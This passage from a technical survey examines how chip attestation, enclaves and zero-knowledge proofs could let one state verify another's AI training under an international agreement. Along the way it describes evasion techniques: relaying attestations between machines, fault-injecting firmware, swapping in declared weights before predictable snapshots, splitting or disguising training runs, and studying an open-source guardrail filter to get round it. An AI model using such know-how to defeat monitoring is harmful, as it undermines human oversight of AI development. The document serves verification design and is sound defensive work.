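The company computes the hashes itself, so a single hash isn't evidence of honest training. But each block starts from the results of its neighbours, and the chain of blocks ends at two fixed points. One is the hash of the starting model, which the company must publish before any contract. The other is the data, which the customer supplies and can hash independently.

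The tests used NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs for training and an Intel Xeon server with SGX and TDX for the repeated blocks, with 16 gigabytes of enclave memory. The table gives the ranges for 2,048 training samples and three block sizes:

| Model | Plain training | Training with AFTUNE | Added time | Data to store | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8 s | 74.0–85.7 s | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 s |
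| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 114.9 s | 128.1–146.6 s | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 s |

These runs used stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimiser. With AdamW, which keeps more internal state, the overhead for the Llama model at the middle block size rose from 21 to 33 percent. Recording answers from the finished models added 4 to 15 percent to the response time. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 13 percent overhead for training on GPUs in confidential mode, so AFTUNE saves little time over attesting the GPU. Its advantage is that it works on GPUs without that mode.

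Storage and checking are more of a burden. At the middle block size, the Llama run produced 146 gigabytes in 76 seconds, a rate of about 166 terabytes per GPU per day. A full check would cover at least 128 blocks at 48 seconds each, or about 1.7 hours of enclave time for roughly a minute of training. Several enclaves can share this work, but the customer would normally check only a sample.

If the company has tampered with k blocks and the customer checks a fraction f of all blocks, the chance of detection is about

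P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k

Sampling catches large frauds more reliably than small ones. If the company skips a quarter of the steps, a 5 percent sample detects it 87 percent of the time. If the company alters a tenth of the weights at a single step, even a 50 percent sample detects it only half the time. Knowing which fraud is likely helps. When the company poisoned a tenth of the data, a 20 percent sample of all blocks caught it 36 percent of the time, but a 10 percent sample of only the blocks that read data caught it 98 percent of the time.

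AFTUNE's hashes cover the inputs, the outputs and everything that passes between blocks. The measured code is the checking program in the enclave, because nothing attests the software on the GPUs. The hashes contain no session value, but the customer knows they are recent because they arrive during the run. State B would lack one of the two fixed points, because it does not supply the data and A will not reveal them. A commitment to the data could replace the missing point. B would then learn that someone could reproduce the declared run from the committed data, but not which chips did the training.

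### Attestation in the role of the proof

The repeated run in AFTUNE is an example of what *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) calls a "Confidential Computing Proof", a term introduced by Russinovich and colleagues for an enclave that checks a claim about secret data and signs the result. The quote serves the same purpose as a zero-knowledge proof. It hides the data and is quick to produce, but its soundness depends on the chip.

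Imamura applies this to a problem that B also has. The bound check works only if someone has read the source code of the approved software, and A may not want to show it. In Imamura's design, two enclaves with public code process the secret source:

- A builder compiles the source and has the chip sign a hash of (h_S, h_conf, m_B), where h_S is the hash of the source, h_conf the hash of the build settings, and m_B the measurement of the resulting program.
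- An auditor runs security tools on the same source and has the chip sign a hash of (h_S, h_conf, h_aux, audit settings, verdict), where h_aux is the hash of any private supporting material, such as a formal proof.

The verifier checks that both quotes contain the same h_S and h_conf, and that m_B matches the measurement of the running program. It learns that the running program comes from source code that produced this verdict. Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python programs for security flaws, in an SGX enclave.

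The signed hashes cover the code, inputs and output, but not a session value. That omission matters less here because the running program can still supply a fresh quote. The verdict is only as reliable as the audit tools, and the developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore advises verifiers to prescribe the audit settings themselves. For B, these could include a test that the training program commits to the same copy of the data it trains on, although no general-purpose tool is likely to settle whether it does.

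Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a Nitro enclave to show that an AI agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter. The enclave runs the filter around the agent and signs Hash(x, r), where x is the user's message and r is the answer. Producing the attestation took 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The whole system was about 34 percent slower than the same agent without an enclave, and it needed a server that cost 18.5 times as much per hour.

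The attestation covers the filter's code. It does not cover the agent, which loads after the measurement, or the language models, which the agent and the filter call over the internet. Hash(x, r) also includes no session value, so a developer could ask the agent the same question many times and show only the answer they prefer, with a valid attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues add that a developer can study the open-source filter and learn to get around it, so their proof should not count as proof of safety.

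### Proving one training step

When the proof is cryptographic, most of the work is in proving the training computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured six provers and compiled published figures for others. The fine-tuning systems all prove low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains only small added matrices.

| Prover | What the proof covers | Model size | Time to prove |
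|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 253 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 327 s |
| VFT | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 17–31 s on 2–4 GPUs |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | 131 s |
| zkLLM | One pass through the model on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s |

Xia and colleagues measured the VeriLoRA figures on one NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The other figures come from each system's developers, who used different hardware, and the zkLLMPoT figure counts only the operations its proof covers. Even so, the table shows how much proofs have improved since the 18-million-parameter benchmark that Allen and colleagues cite. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim that it can prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single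 GPU. That would be much faster than any other system they list, but no independent reviewer has confirmed it.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, one proved step took about 11,100 times as long as the plain step, which works out at 23 milliseconds for the plain step. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take 23 seconds to run and 70 hours to prove on the same GPU. Verification took another 40 seconds per step, so B would spend far longer checking the proof than repeating the step. The proof is useful to B only because it keeps the data secret. VFT combines the proofs of many steps into one and reports verification in under 0.2 seconds.

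Ordinary training would be harder to prove than LoRA. Existing provers commit to the fixed weights once and refer back to that commitment at every step. The commitment took VeriLoRA between 156 and 554 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. If every weight changes at every step, the prover must recommit to all of them each time. zkLLMPoT avoids this by proving only that the committed final model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. The proving work does not grow with the length of the training run, but the proof gives B no information about the data A used.

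Linking a proof to committed weights takes little of this time. VeriLoRA spent about 11.5 of the 253 seconds opening the fixed weights, which means proving that the computation used the committed values, and this did not change with the length of the input. The link is easy to leave out, though. In the reworked version of zkLLM's public code that Xia and colleagues tested, the values of the weights were not bound to the claim, so a proof still verified after someone had changed them. With such a prover, the report data field could contain the right commitment and the proof could verify, even though the proof was not about those weights. B therefore has to confirm that the relation behind the verification key uses every commitment in the statement.

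### Hashing a checkpoint and proving the hash

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Suppose A's model has 8 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. A checkpoint without the optimiser's state then takes 16 gigabytes.

In tests by Xia and colleagues, BLAKE3 used about 12 percent of an A100's measured memory bandwidth of 1.36 terabytes per second. If the program reads each byte once, it hashes about 160 gigabytes per second, so hashing the checkpoint on the chip takes 0.1 seconds.

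Proving the hash depends on the hash function. The designers of Poseidon, a hash function made for proofs, count about 240 multiplications for 64 bytes of input, and about 27,000 for SHA-256. The checkpoint consists of 250 million pieces of 64 bytes, so the proof involves

SHA-256: 250 million × 27,000 ≈ 6.8 trillion multiplications

Poseidon: 250 million × 240 = 60 billion multiplications

Xia and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a server processor needed 463 seconds to commit to 2²⁸ numbers (about 268 million) and prove a statement about them. If the prover has to commit to one number per multiplication, the times are roughly these:

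| Method | Numbers to commit to | Time on a server processor |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a SHA-256 hash | 6.8 trillion | 135 days |
| Prove a Poseidon hash | 60 billion | 29 hours |
| Commit to the weights directly with the proof system's own scheme | 8 billion | 4 hours |

These are rough estimates. Proof systems designed for operations on single bits would do better on SHA-256. The Poseidon figure is probably too low, because the benchmark used 4-byte numbers while the Poseidon count assumes numbers of about 32 bytes. The benchmark comes from a study of a programmable chip that produced these proofs up to 65 times faster, which would bring SHA-256 down to about two days.

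The design in the last row requires no hash proof, because the attested software commits to the weights in the prover's own form. The commitment takes minutes on a GPU instead of hours, judging by VeriLoRA's 156 to 554 seconds. If A's software did this once an hour, it would use up to about 15 percent of one GPU's time. A would have to prove a standard hash only for checkpoints whose standard hashes it had already published, such as those in AFTUNE's BLAKE3 records.

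### The bound check applied to the prototypes

The next table shows which of the four items each prototype's joining value covers. It includes Gopalakrishna's system for comparison.

| System | Hardware | Code | Inputs | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castillo and colleagues | Nitro Enclaves and a zkVM | Yes | Private inputs only | Yes | No |
| Jin, Zhang and colleagues (AFTUNE) | Ordinary GPUs, with SGX or TDX for the repeated blocks | Only the checking program | Yes | Yes | No, but the customer receives the hashes during the run |
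| Imamura | SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the running program can supply a fresh quote |
| Jin, Duan and colleagues | Nitro Enclaves | Only the filter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gopalakrishna | Simulated attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one system covers all four items, and it ran with a mock attestation authority. The four systems that ran on real enclaves leave the session out of the signed or hashed value. Adding a nonce to a hash takes almost no computation, so this omission is a gap in the designs, not a hardware limit.

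The parts of these prototypes worked together at the scales tested, which were a small neural network for the mixed chain and a 14-billion-parameter model for AFTUNE. None of the prototypes ran on a training cluster. Their security tests were also limited. Jin, Duan and colleagues changed the filter's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times, and a byte of the answer 100 times, and the verifier caught every change. They did not try to relay an attestation from another machine or steal a key.

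All four systems on real enclaves assume that the hardware is secure. Castillo and colleagues exclude side-channel and fault attacks, Imamura excludes physical attacks from the protocol analysis, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks on the enclave from theirs. The Nitro systems depend on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machines on a server. Amazon's customers may accept this, but A would run its own data centre.

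If A has extracted the attestation key of the machine that repeats AFTUNE's blocks, A can sign a favourable verdict for any block that B selects. B would then have only hashes that A computed. If VeriLoRA's proof replaced the repeated run, a stolen key would not let A prove a false training step, but each step would take thousands of times longer.

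## Tying chip attestations to a proved AI training run

State A's declared run could occupy thousands of chips for months, and none of the prototypes came near that scale. Several design studies deal with runs of this size, some between states that distrust each other. Few use a cryptographic proof, because proving a full training run still takes far too much computation. Instead, an inspector, or a device that both states trust, repeats parts of the training. B still has to check that the chips did the work being repeated.

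### Signed snapshots and a training transcript

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a design that later studies build on. (Chinchilla is a language model from the company DeepMind.) It is meant to let governments check that nobody uses large numbers of AI chips for training that breaks agreed rules. The check works like this:

1. From time to time, firmware on each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, hashes it and logs the signed hash. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each hash covers only that chip's part of the weights, its shard.
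2. The developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the data, the program with its settings, and intermediate copies of the weights, which is enough for someone else to repeat the run.
3. An inspector picks chips and collects the hashes they logged.
4. For each hash, the developer names the point in the transcript where it arose and supplies the stored shard. The inspector hashes the shard and compares.
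5. The inspector repeats some segments of the training, each from one stored copy of the weights to the next, and checks that the result agrees with the stored copy within a tolerance.

The hash of the shard links the chip's attestation to the proved training run. Step 4 ties the transcript to the chip, and step 5 shows that the transcript describes real training. The two steps compare values differently. Repeating the computation gives slightly different weights and therefore a different hash, so the inspector cannot look up the repeated result in the log. The developer has to keep the exact bytes that the chip hashed. Jin, Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in AFTUNE.

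A will not show B its data or weights, so Shavit proposes rerunning the segments on a cluster that both sides trust. This cluster serves the same purpose as the proof system in the earlier examples. A must be confident that only the verdict leaves the cluster, and B must be confident that A has not tampered with it.

The firmware is another weak point. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack on chips that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, and an unprotected chip may then accept the replacement. A could use such firmware to make the chip log the hash of any weights A chose, without extracting the chip's key.

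### What 300 random checks can catch

Suppose a fraction q of the logged snapshots has no honest explanation, because the chips were training something else at the time. An inspector who draws n snapshots at random finds at least one of these with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1 percent of the snapshots are unexplained and the inspector checks 300 at random, the probability of finding at least one unexplained snapshot is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The total number of snapshots hardly matters. If 100,000 chips each log one hash a day for 100 days, there are 10 million hashes, and checking 300 is still enough. If only 0.1 percent are unexplained, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 for the same probability.

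One percent of such a cluster is 1,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, together they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ in 100 days. That is roughly a third of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). On these assumptions, 300 checks would probably expose a hidden run well below that threshold.

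Now suppose the inspector skips step 4 and draws 300 segments from the transcript instead of 300 hashes from the chips. A has trained a harmless model on other machines and kept an accurate record of it. Every segment repeats correctly, so the fraction of faulty segments is zero, and

P = 1 − (1 − 0)³⁰⁰ = 0

More checks would not help, because A wrote everything the inspector is sampling. The matching works only because A cannot write the chips' logs. Without step 5, A could still hand over the right shards with an invented account of how the training produced them.

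The inspector must also draw the sample after A can no longer change the evidence. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that a customer has outsourced, has the provider publish the root of a Merkle tree over its saved training states when the run ends. The checkers choose which intervals to repeat only after that. The provider computes the root without an attesting chip. OVIG can accept this because the task is public and fixes the data order, so the checkers know in advance what each interval should compute. State B does not know what A set out to train, so a published root would stop A from changing its transcript after the draw, but the transcript could still describe a different run from the one the chips performed.

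### Designs from 2025 and 2026

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step instead of occasional snapshots, and is meant to let researchers show which data a model did and did not train on. A program next to the training code writes a signed record of each step, containing a hash of the data, a hash of the optimiser's state, and a short sketch of the weights before and after the step. The sketch after one step must equal the sketch before the next, and each record depends on the one before it, so the developer cannot insert an extra step unnoticed. The system also reruns a random 1 percent of the steps during training.

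The sketch of a weight matrix θ is a hash of the product

r = θQ

where Q is a fixed matrix with far fewer columns than θ. If a developer secretly adds a change Δ to the weights, the sketch stays the same only if ΔQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change cannot be confined to a few weights, which makes it easier for the repeated steps to catch. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 19 percent longer with the records and 11 percent more memory. In their tests, the system caught nearly all substitutions of training data large enough to poison a model.

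For B, the weak point is the signature, which comes from an obfuscated program that hides its keys in its own code and runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma's security proofs assume that a zkVM produces the signature, but the fast version does not use one. It relies instead on what they call an engineering assumption, that the developer can neither extract the program nor imitate it. That may hold for a leaderboard of academic results, but a state can have a team of specialists spend months trying to do either. The records therefore tie the steps firmly to one another but not to a chip. The verifier also needs the complete starting state of the training.

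Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) return to signing in hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor". Petrie and Aarne work out the technical options. In the simplest, which resembles Shavit's, the device takes memory snapshots at random times and keeps their hashes. In an audit, the developer supplies the matching snapshots with the code and data that explain them. Petrie and Aarne expect such audits to take skilled engineers a lot of time and to reveal sensitive details about the developer's methods.

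Petrie and Aarne recommend a more ambitious version for long-term research, which they call "a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof". The developer declares each operation, for example a matrix multiplication on certain blocks of data. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the network, where it can see these blocks, and recomputes a random part of each result. The data block itself is the joining value, because the same device sees the inputs and outputs, repeats the arithmetic and signs the verdict. Nothing has to be matched up afterwards, and the developer does not have to show anyone its model. As with Imamura's audit enclave, soundness depends on the device.

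| Design | What produces the joining value | Joining value | How the work is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Firmware on the AI chip | Hash of a weight shard | Repeat sampled segments on a trusted cluster |
| Jin, Zhang and colleagues | The company's own software | Hashes at the edges of each block | Repeat sampled blocks in an attested enclave |
| *OVIG* | The training provider | Merkle root of the saved states | Repeat sampled intervals |
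| Liu and Sharma | An obfuscated program | Sketches and data hashes for every step | Repeat 1 percent of steps during training |
| Petrie and Aarne | A separate guarantee processor | Blocks of data that pass through it | Repeat a random part of each operation |

Only Shavit's design and Petrie and Aarne's design take the joining value from hardware, and both exist only on paper. Liu and Sharma's system and AFTUNE have run on real models, but their joining values come from software the developer controls.

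*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six largely independent layers of verification, so it does not rely on any one of these links. The layers include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and measures that involve people, such as whistleblower programs. A would have to get past several of them at once. This is a sensible response to unproven hardware, but the more verification depends on people and inspections, the less B learns from cryptography.

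### Processor and accelerator in one report

An AI server produces one attestation for its virtual machine and another for its GPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the GPU's report contains measurements and a block of data that identifies the GPU's firmware and driver. The training program appears only in the virtual machine's measurements, so B needs both attestations.

If A sends the quote and the GPU report separately, they can come from two machines. One server could load the approved software but train nothing, while another trains the secret model on genuine GPUs. A could then send the quote from the first and the GPU report from the second, and every signature would be valid.

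Some newer systems put the GPU's evidence inside the processor's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that runs workloads on machines with untrusted owners. Software in the virtual machine obtains the GPU's report, adds details about the machine, and places the result in the report data field of the TDX quote. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in confidential VMs, also includes the GPU's evidence in one combined report for the server. It treats the processor as the anchor of trust because an NVIDIA GPU's confidential mode works only with a processor that supports confidential computing.

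Nesting the reports stops A from swapping the GPU's report after the processor has signed, but the quote still shows only that software in the virtual machine received that report. The report travels through the host, which A controls, so A could repeat the cuckoo attack inside a data centre by having the host fetch the report from a GPU in another server.

NVIDIA's encrypted link between the processor and the GPU helps tie the attestation to the training run. Asad and Grunseid explain that the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the attestation has passed. As long as the report and the session belong to the same GPU, the host cannot send the training data to a different GPU, because the other GPU could not decrypt it. *Decentralized Compute* adds a rule that all later attestation requests must come from the same network address, but State A runs its own network and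 could easily get around this rule.

*Proof of Cloud* calls a related trick the mix-and-match proxy attack. Its TPM-based remedy covers the processor's side and relies on NVIDIA's mechanism for the accelerator. Shavit considered physically pairing each accelerator with one host processor. An inspector can check this pairing during a visit, which suits B better than a rule enforced by software.

AFTUNE trusts only the processor because support for protected execution varies between kinds of accelerator, and because Jin, Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to train large models inside protected environments. Asad and Grunseid measured a modest slowdown on protected GPUs, which weakens the objection for a single server. The objection still stands for a run across thousands of GPUs, because nobody has published measurements at that scale.

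### Thousands of chips and one statement

A proof of the declared run would have a single statement, x = (p, c_D, c_0, c_T). In a large cluster, each chip holds one shard of the weights and processes one slice of the data, so no single chip can compute c_D or c_T. B receives thousands of reports about local values and has to determine from them that the chips worked on the same run and that nobody altered the data sent between them.

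Shavit's design doesn't need one combined report, because each shard hash can be checked separately and the transcript records how the shards fit together. AFTUNE instead divides large arrays into chunks, hashes them in parallel on the accelerator and merges the hashes into one commitment, but A's software would do the merging.

Petrie and Aarne also want to control which chips exchange data. They describe this procedure:

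1. The developer declares which chips will communicate, using a unique identifier for each.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its partners in a local table, or asks an outside authority for permission and receives the keys with the approval.
3. It generates a random session key and sends it to each approved partner, encrypted with that partner's public key.
4. From then on, the chips encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange.

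An undeclared chip cannot decrypt the traffic, and B could require the list of participants before the run starts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, would take about 3 percent of the computing power of an NVIDIA H100. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell servers already encrypt NVLink. A notable weakness of the procedure is that each chip uses the same session key for all its partners, so an attacker who breaks into one device can read or forge messages from every chip that sends to it.

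A full log of the computation would become too large for any single device. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator starts about 10 operations per second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. With 100,000 accelerators, the log would grow by a gigabyte per second, and with a million it would grow faster than a solid-state drive can handle. The devices would have to divide the analysis among themselves in a way that depends on the rule they are checking.

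Petrie and Aarne have a more complete answer for limits on the total amount of computation. In their scheme, each device keeps a list of all chips that could have influenced its data, with the number of operations each has performed, and attaches the list to everything it sends. A device that receives a list adds any new chips to its own and keeps the higher number for chips already on its list.

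A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip 2, which performs 1,000 more and returns a total of 3,000. If chip 1 added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, it records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip 2, which gives the correct 3,000. The list takes about 30 megabytes for a million chips, little compared with the gigabytes they normally exchange. The finished weights leave the cluster with a signed certificate that contains the list.

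This lets one signed statement cover thousands of chips, but the statement includes only the amount of computation. B could use it to check compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but not to learn which data the chips used. No published design extends it to the commitments in x.

### A report from the start of a run that lasts months

*AMD SEV-SNP* explains that an attestation measures what the virtual machine loaded at launch. The measurement is therefore the same on the ninetieth day of training as on the first, and evidence of what happened during training has to come from the report data field or from another source.

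One option is to keep requesting quotes from each machine after it has started, as other members of the network do in *Decentralized Compute*. A quote every hour shows B that the virtual machine is still running and started from the approved software, but not what it did in that hour. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that even paying cloud customers often receive guarantees about the platform and the launch, but little or no insight into the code that runs afterwards.

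Weight snapshots fill some of this gap because they capture the state of the training itself. They must be taken at unpredictable times. If A knew that a chip would take a snapshot at noon, it could copy the declared weights back into the chip's memory just before. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which a server can replace within seconds, so A would lose almost no computing time and could explain every snapshot. With random times, the share of unexplained snapshots roughly equals the share of time the chips spent on the hidden run. This is the q in the sampling formula. Petrie and Aarne specify random times for this kind of logging.

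Liu and Sharma's records link each step to the next but can leave time between steps unaccounted for. A could run the declared training at 90 percent of full speed and use the chips for something else between steps, and the chain of records would still look complete. To notice this, B would have to know how fast the run should have gone or count everything the chips did. Petrie and Aarne therefore require a trustworthy clock in each device and access to the data the chip processes.

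Over months, the software may also need repairs, and B has to approve each new version. For updates to the device that does the checking, Petrie and Aarne propose that it accept new code only if a set number of named parties have signed it, say three out of five. Neither A nor B could then change the rules alone, but both would depend on the other parties to get a security flaw repaired quickly.

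### Rounded training and exact proofs

A computer that stores numbers with limited precision can get different sums from the same numbers, depending on the order it adds them. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers at a time in an order that can change from run to run. Two honest training runs on the same data therefore end with different weights, and the hashes of those weights are unrelated.

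Designs based on repetition accept small differences between the original run and the repeat, up to a tolerance. The inspector restarts each segment from stored weights, so the differences have little time to grow. But the tolerance also lets A deviate slightly in each segment, and these deviations can add up because each segment begins where the last one ended. If A may deviate by one part in 100,000 in each of 10,000 segments, and always does so in the same direction, the total could reach 10 percent.

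Liu and Sharma tested how much an attacker gains from this kind of freedom. They tried to change the behaviour of a trained 100-million-parameter model on chosen texts without changing its sketch or its behaviour on the training texts. They even restricted the changes to directions that the sketch should miss. Every altered model in their published results failed the sketch check at a tolerance of one part in 100,000. The experiment covers one large change at the end of training, so it does not show what an attacker could do with small changes over thousands of steps.

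Another approach is to make the repetition exact. Liu and Sharma extract the compiled program for each training step. The program has no hidden state, so the system can repeat it without side effects. Xia and colleagues mention a scheme in which several providers run the same computation after removing the hardware's sources of randomness, and a referee settles any disputes. The scheme needs at least one honest provider, but all the providers in A's data centre work for A.

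The mismatch is worse with a cryptographic proof. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas the numbers in a proof are between 31 and about 256 bits wide. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured start by converting the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. Their proofs are exact but certify a slightly different training run from the one on the chip, so the bound check can reject an honest A.

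Nobody has published a way to make the chip's final weights match the proof's for a full training run. Xia and colleagues include number formats that suit proofs in their research agenda. If chips trained in such a format, the chip and the prover could compute the same c_T, but today's chips would probably train much more slowly in it. A proof that covers only the finished model's score, like zkLLMPoT's, avoids the problem. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 paper in which Peigné, Nguyen and Wang claim that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible. The provers that Xia and colleagues tested can handle only fine-tuning that keeps most of the weights fixed, so the claim about frontier training needs a working demonstration.

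### Runs that A does not declare

If all of this worked, B would know that certain chips ran program p on the committed data and produced the committed weights. Even a perfect binding would cover only the run that B saw, so A could still train another model at another time or on other chips.

Snapshots can expose undeclared runs that quotes would miss. A chip issues a quote when A's software requests one, so A decides which runs leave a trace. Shavit's firmware logs whatever weights are in memory, and A must explain all of them, so an undeclared run on a monitored chip leaves unexplained hashes. But the log covers only monitored chips. Shavit's plan also calls for tracking AI chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can secretly gather a large number of them. It deliberately exempts consumer devices. The replica servers allegedly shown to inspectors suggest that a determined smuggler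 would be hard to catch.

A can also describe a run on monitored chips misleadingly. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80 percent of a data centre answers users' questions and 20 percent trains models, when all of it works on one large training run. The developer could also split a large run into several smaller ones that look unrelated, each starting from the results of the last.

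Petrie and Aarne's list of operations reveals that a run was split into stages only if the devices can identify the source of incoming data. They propose logging a hash of everything that enters the cluster. An auditor then has to confirm what the data are, or A has to show that they existed some time ago. If the devices stopped every run at 10²⁶ operations and accepted outside data only after three months, Petrie and Aarne calculate that A would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations in stages. The rule would also delay honest users who want to train on recent data.

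Training can also be disguised as ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, and producing the attempts looks like answering questions. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, proposes keeping more than 95 percent of a chip's capacity busy with verifiable filler work, so that under 5 percent remains for secret attempts. It also suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or repeating outputs so that almost nothing can leave the data centre hidden inside them. Its author guesses that any one of these measures would make training with today's algorithms infeasible, and that developing new algorithms would take at least a year. The post reports no test of this guess.

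*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys proposals to prevent undeclared runs rather than detect them. In some, chips start a large run only after every party to the agreement has signed an approval. A would then have a reason to declare its runs, but B could veto them.

A rule about training can also miss much of a model's ability, which Ansari argues now comes from how people use it, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In one illustration, such use lets a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling this use. In expert ratings, which are not measurements, none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A second rater assessed how close seven of the mechanisms are to use and agreed on five.

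### What remains to be built

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of AI chips that can sign data securely as medium and estimates one to three years of work. Many chips already have the function, but it is unclear how well it withstands an attacker, so new chips may be necessary. The paper rates the feasibility of tamper-evident chips as high and estimates one to five years. It considers the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure the main difficulties for flexHEG. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation that cloud companies sell and attestation that would resist a state with physical access to the chips.

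In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped for a system ready for large data centres by 2027. They outlined a program of 10 to 100 million dollars:

| Part | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to assess existing network cards, 10–40 to design a new processor |
| Log of declared operations | About 24 person-years |

These parts would still have to be combined and tested on a real cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the device into the leading chip designs, and that another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips stopped mattering for the most advanced training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin. A replacement for the network card could be ready sooner, but the manufacturers or the data centre's operators would have to help install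 it.

In this plan, the device repeats parts of the work and signs the result. There is no cryptographic proof of training, so if A breaks into the device, B has no independent way to check the result.
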